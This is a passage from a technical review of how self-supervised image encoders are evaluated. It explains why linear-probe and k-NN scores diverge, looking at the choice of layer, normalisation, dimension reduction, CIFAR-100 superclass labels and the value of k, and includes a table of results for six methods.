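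The choice of layer has a much clearer effect. Weng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, VICReg and SwAV, and measured several layers of the same network on the same images. The first hidden layer of the projection head had almost the same linear accuracy as the encoder's output, which is one linear layer earlier, but clearly weaker clustering. This is the closest experimental match to the argument that a linear map can change distances without changing the accuracy of the best linear probe.

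Clustering got worse late in training at the end of the projection head, even as it kept improving at the encoder's output. The loss is computed on the head's output, so a low loss does not mean that those vectors form good clusters. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar for most methods, but not for SwAV or BYOL. A study that clusters the output of one layer and trains its linear probe on another could therefore report a gap between the two scores that has little to do with the encoder.

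Marks and colleagues scored the same encoders with and without normalisation, standardising each coordinate for k-NN and adding batch normalisation before the linear probe. Accuracy rose considerably for SimSiam and for MaskFeat, a masked-reconstruction method, but did not change for DINO. Standardising changes the distances between embeddings but not how well the best linear probe can do, so the improvement in linear probing must come from easier training. Poorly scaled embeddings can therefore lower both scores, and comparing a normalised linear probe with unnormalised k-NN would exaggerate the gap between the two scores.

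The evidence on embedding dimension is less direct. While choosing their settings on ImageNet data, Lowe and colleagues tried clustering the original embeddings and versions reduced by principal component analysis (PCA) or by UMAP or a similar method. For pretrained encoders, UMAP usually worked best, and its results were similar with 5 dimensions and with 200. This suggests that high dimension is not the whole problem, since PCA also reduces it but usually helped less.

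UMAP builds its map from a graph of near neighbours, so it can draw together a long, curved group that k-means would cut into pieces. Spectral clustering, which starts from a similar graph, did best on the original or PCA-reduced embeddings. Both results fit the idea that the encoders get local neighbourhoods right more often than they form compact, round groups. Most of the published clustering scores were measured after UMAP had rearranged the embeddings, and k-means on the original distances would usually do worse.

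The choice of labels can change the gap even when the embeddings stay the same. The classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 broader groups, such as flowers and large carnivores. Weng and colleagues scored the same encoders with both sets of labels, using $k=5$ throughout.

| Method | 100 classes: linear / k-NN | Gap | 20 groups: linear / k-NN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 65.8 / 53.2 | 12.6 | 72.5 / 67.2 | 5.3 |
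| SwAV | 64.9 / 53.3 | 11.6 | 70.0 / 66.3 | 3.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | 68.8 / 58.2 | 10.6 | 76.4 / 68.6 | 7.8 |
| DINO | 66.8 / 56.2 | 10.6 | 72.9 / 70.2 | 2.7 |
| VICReg | 68.5 / 56.3 | 12.2 | 74.3 / 69.9 | 4.4 |
| ReSA | 72.2 / 66.8 | 5.4 | 79.8 / 78.8 | 1.0 |

When the 100 classes are merged into 20 groups, the gap between linear probing and k-NN shrinks for every method, by as much as 7.9 points for SwAV and DINO. K-NN benefits because a neighbour from the wrong class often belongs to the right group, whereas a linear probe now has to recognise all five classes in a group with one set of weights. The k-NN ranking also changes. MoCo-v3 has higher k-NN accuracy than DINO and VICReg on the 100 classes but lower accuracy than both on the 20 groups. Its linear probing accuracy is higher than theirs in both cases.

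This comparison holds the encoder fixed, but merging classes also gives each label five times as many examples. Isolating the effect of the number of labelled images would require keeping the classes the same and varying how many labelled images k-NN and the linear probe receive. Marks and colleagues varied that number only for fine-tuning.

The choice of $k$ explains little of the gap. For six encoders that Weng and colleagues tested on ImageNet, raising $k$ from 5 to 20 increased accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. On smaller datasets the effect could be larger, and it could be positive or negative. For MoCo-v3, the same change raised accuracy on bird species from 46.8% to 50.4% but lowered it on flower species from 83.4% to 80.9%.
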